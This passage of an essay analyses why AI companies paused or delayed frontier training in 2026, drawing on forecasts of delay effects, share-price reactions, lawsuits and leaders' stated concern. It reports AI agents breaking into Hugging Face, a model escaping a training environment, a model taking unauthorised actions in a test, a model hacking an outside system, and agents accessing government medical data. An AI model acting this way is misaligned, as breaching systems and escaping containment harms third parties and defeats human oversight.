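Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may matter for Anthropic's competitive position but do little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. He thinks the model behind the estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

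The 14-day wait sounds smaller but could matter more, because it would apply again to each new generation of models.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
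| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

The last two rows come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not independent support for Lifland's. They also explain that six 14-day waits, one per generation, would cause a total delay of less than 84 days, because researchers would spend each wait working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

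Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 37 days is about a tenth of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h. After reading the new essay, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

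The criticism is fair if the question is how much safer the world became. But what Anthropic gave up is better evidence of whether concern predicts decisions, and six weeks of its lead is a real sacrifice. Investors didn't treat it as one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the news. Each founder held about 240 million shares and so gained roughly $1.8 billion that morning, before pledged donations. The founders could not have counted on this gain, as the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price a week earlier.

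### Google, Meta and SpaceX

According to Axios, every major AI company had reported a cybersecurity incident by mid-August. On 2 September, Nolan said Anthropic was only the second leading company, after OpenAI, to reveal a training pause.

| Company | Incident | Response | Leaders' concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face; a model escaped a training environment | Two training pauses and a shelved model | Altman had softened his warnings but was repeating them by September |
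| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test; one other incident | Paused some training for several weeks | High |
| Meta | A model in development hacked an outside system | Disclosed it; no pause announced by early September | Low for Mark Zuckerberg, higher for Alexandr Wang |
| Google | Included in Axios' general statement | No pause announced by early September | High for Demis Hassabis, who stepped aside in August; low for Sundar Pichai |
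| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Included in Axios' general statement | No pause announced by early September | High for Elon Musk |

Only Meta's row allows much of a comparison. Meta's model reached the internet because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that one of its own models attacked a real website after a similar mistake by the testing company Irregular, which paused its evaluations. A fault at an outside tester is a weaker reason to stop training than a break-in that goes unnoticed for a week, so the fact that Meta didn't pause is weak evidence about Zuckerberg's beliefs.

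The entries for Google and SpaceX don't show how serious their incidents were. Still, Musk's company again announced less restraint than his warnings would suggest, and Altman's announced more.

### Concern, incidents, pressure or rivals?

The incidents best explain the timing of the pauses. OpenAI paused development over safety for the first time within weeks of discovering the attack, and paused again five days after an escape. Anthropic's first pause also followed incidents. The two companies' leaders had talked very differently about existential risk for years, but the companies behaved similarly once their models had attacked real systems, which is what would happen if clear danger leads all boards to act alike.

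A company unconcerned about existential risk might have done the same for commercial reasons. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that OpenAI cannot last long if its products are unreliable, so safety is part of the product. Few businesses would buy an agent that might hack an unrelated party. The argument fits the first pause and the shelved model quite well, but it is less convincing for Anthropic's November delay, which concerned a model that did not exist yet.

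Much of the outside pressure came too late to cause the first pause. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the polls on extinction came in September, and the lawsuits came later. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Four days later California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). In August OpenAI's lawyers may have expected such a case, but nobody had filed one.

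Staff pressure did come early enough that it could have contributed to the pauses. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement eventually signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and Pachocki, and both their companies endorsed it within hours. Some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the statement. But because company leaders also signed it, the effect of staff pressure is hard to separate from that of leaders' own concern.

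Federal pressure on AI companies was mixed. Members of Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, but in September President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives met Trump in Washington. It may have wanted to look responsible at the meeting, but that would not explain why it gave up a finished product to do so.

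Rivals' moves probably affected what the companies announced more than what they did. Anthropic's first pause must have started around the time OpenAI announced its own, or earlier, so the pause was not simply an imitation, though the decision to announce it might have been. Nolan describes two companies competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers.

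A slower rival also makes a pause cheaper. In the earlier example based on Jared Kaplan's argument, a pause that cut Anthropic's chance of winning from 30% to 20% had to lower its own risk by more than five percentage points. Suppose that OpenAI has slowed down as well, so that the same pause cuts Anthropic's chance only to 27%. The required reduction is then

(0.30 − 0.27) × (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.27 ≈ 0.011,

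or just over one point. Amodei could have been exactly as worried in November as he was in February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, and still have reached a different decision.

Amodei calls his own theory of how rivals affect one another a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, concern at one company changes decisions at others, so comparing the companies would understate the effect of concern.

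Leaders' concern is most useful for explaining what these other causes do not. After the attack on Hugging Face, nearly any management would have tightened security. Delaying a model that had not yet caused any problems required some further belief about the future, which Amodei had expressed for years. But this is a single decision by one leader, and it followed a summer that had also alarmed people who were previously calm.

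### Should a company decide at all?

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 but should never have been the one to decide. A company that profits from having the best model has a reason to judge it safe, and OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its agents. When those agents accessed Australian government medical data, OpenAI apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, Google, Meta and SpaceX have strong reasons to catch up while it waits. On this view, it is a mistake to care much about what directors believe, because the public did not choose them and cannot remove them.

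The reply is that somebody has to decide whether to release a model, and for most models the law leaves that choice to the developer. OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1, and launching it would also have been OpenAI's choice. When the government intervened in June over two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6, it was improvising responses to particular cases. Until a public body regularly assesses models before release, a careful director is better than a careless one, and a director who refuses to decide lets the launch go ahead.

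This is an argument for choosing directors carefully in the meantime, not for keeping the arrangement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down. Amodei wants a law that would let the government, after a defined process, block releases and internal training when the risk is unacceptable. Lifland expects many huge problems with such a law, but he agrees with the proposal because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

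Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much slowing is enough. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. Although both are very worried about AI, a government would get quite different decisions depending on which of them it appointed to run such a process.
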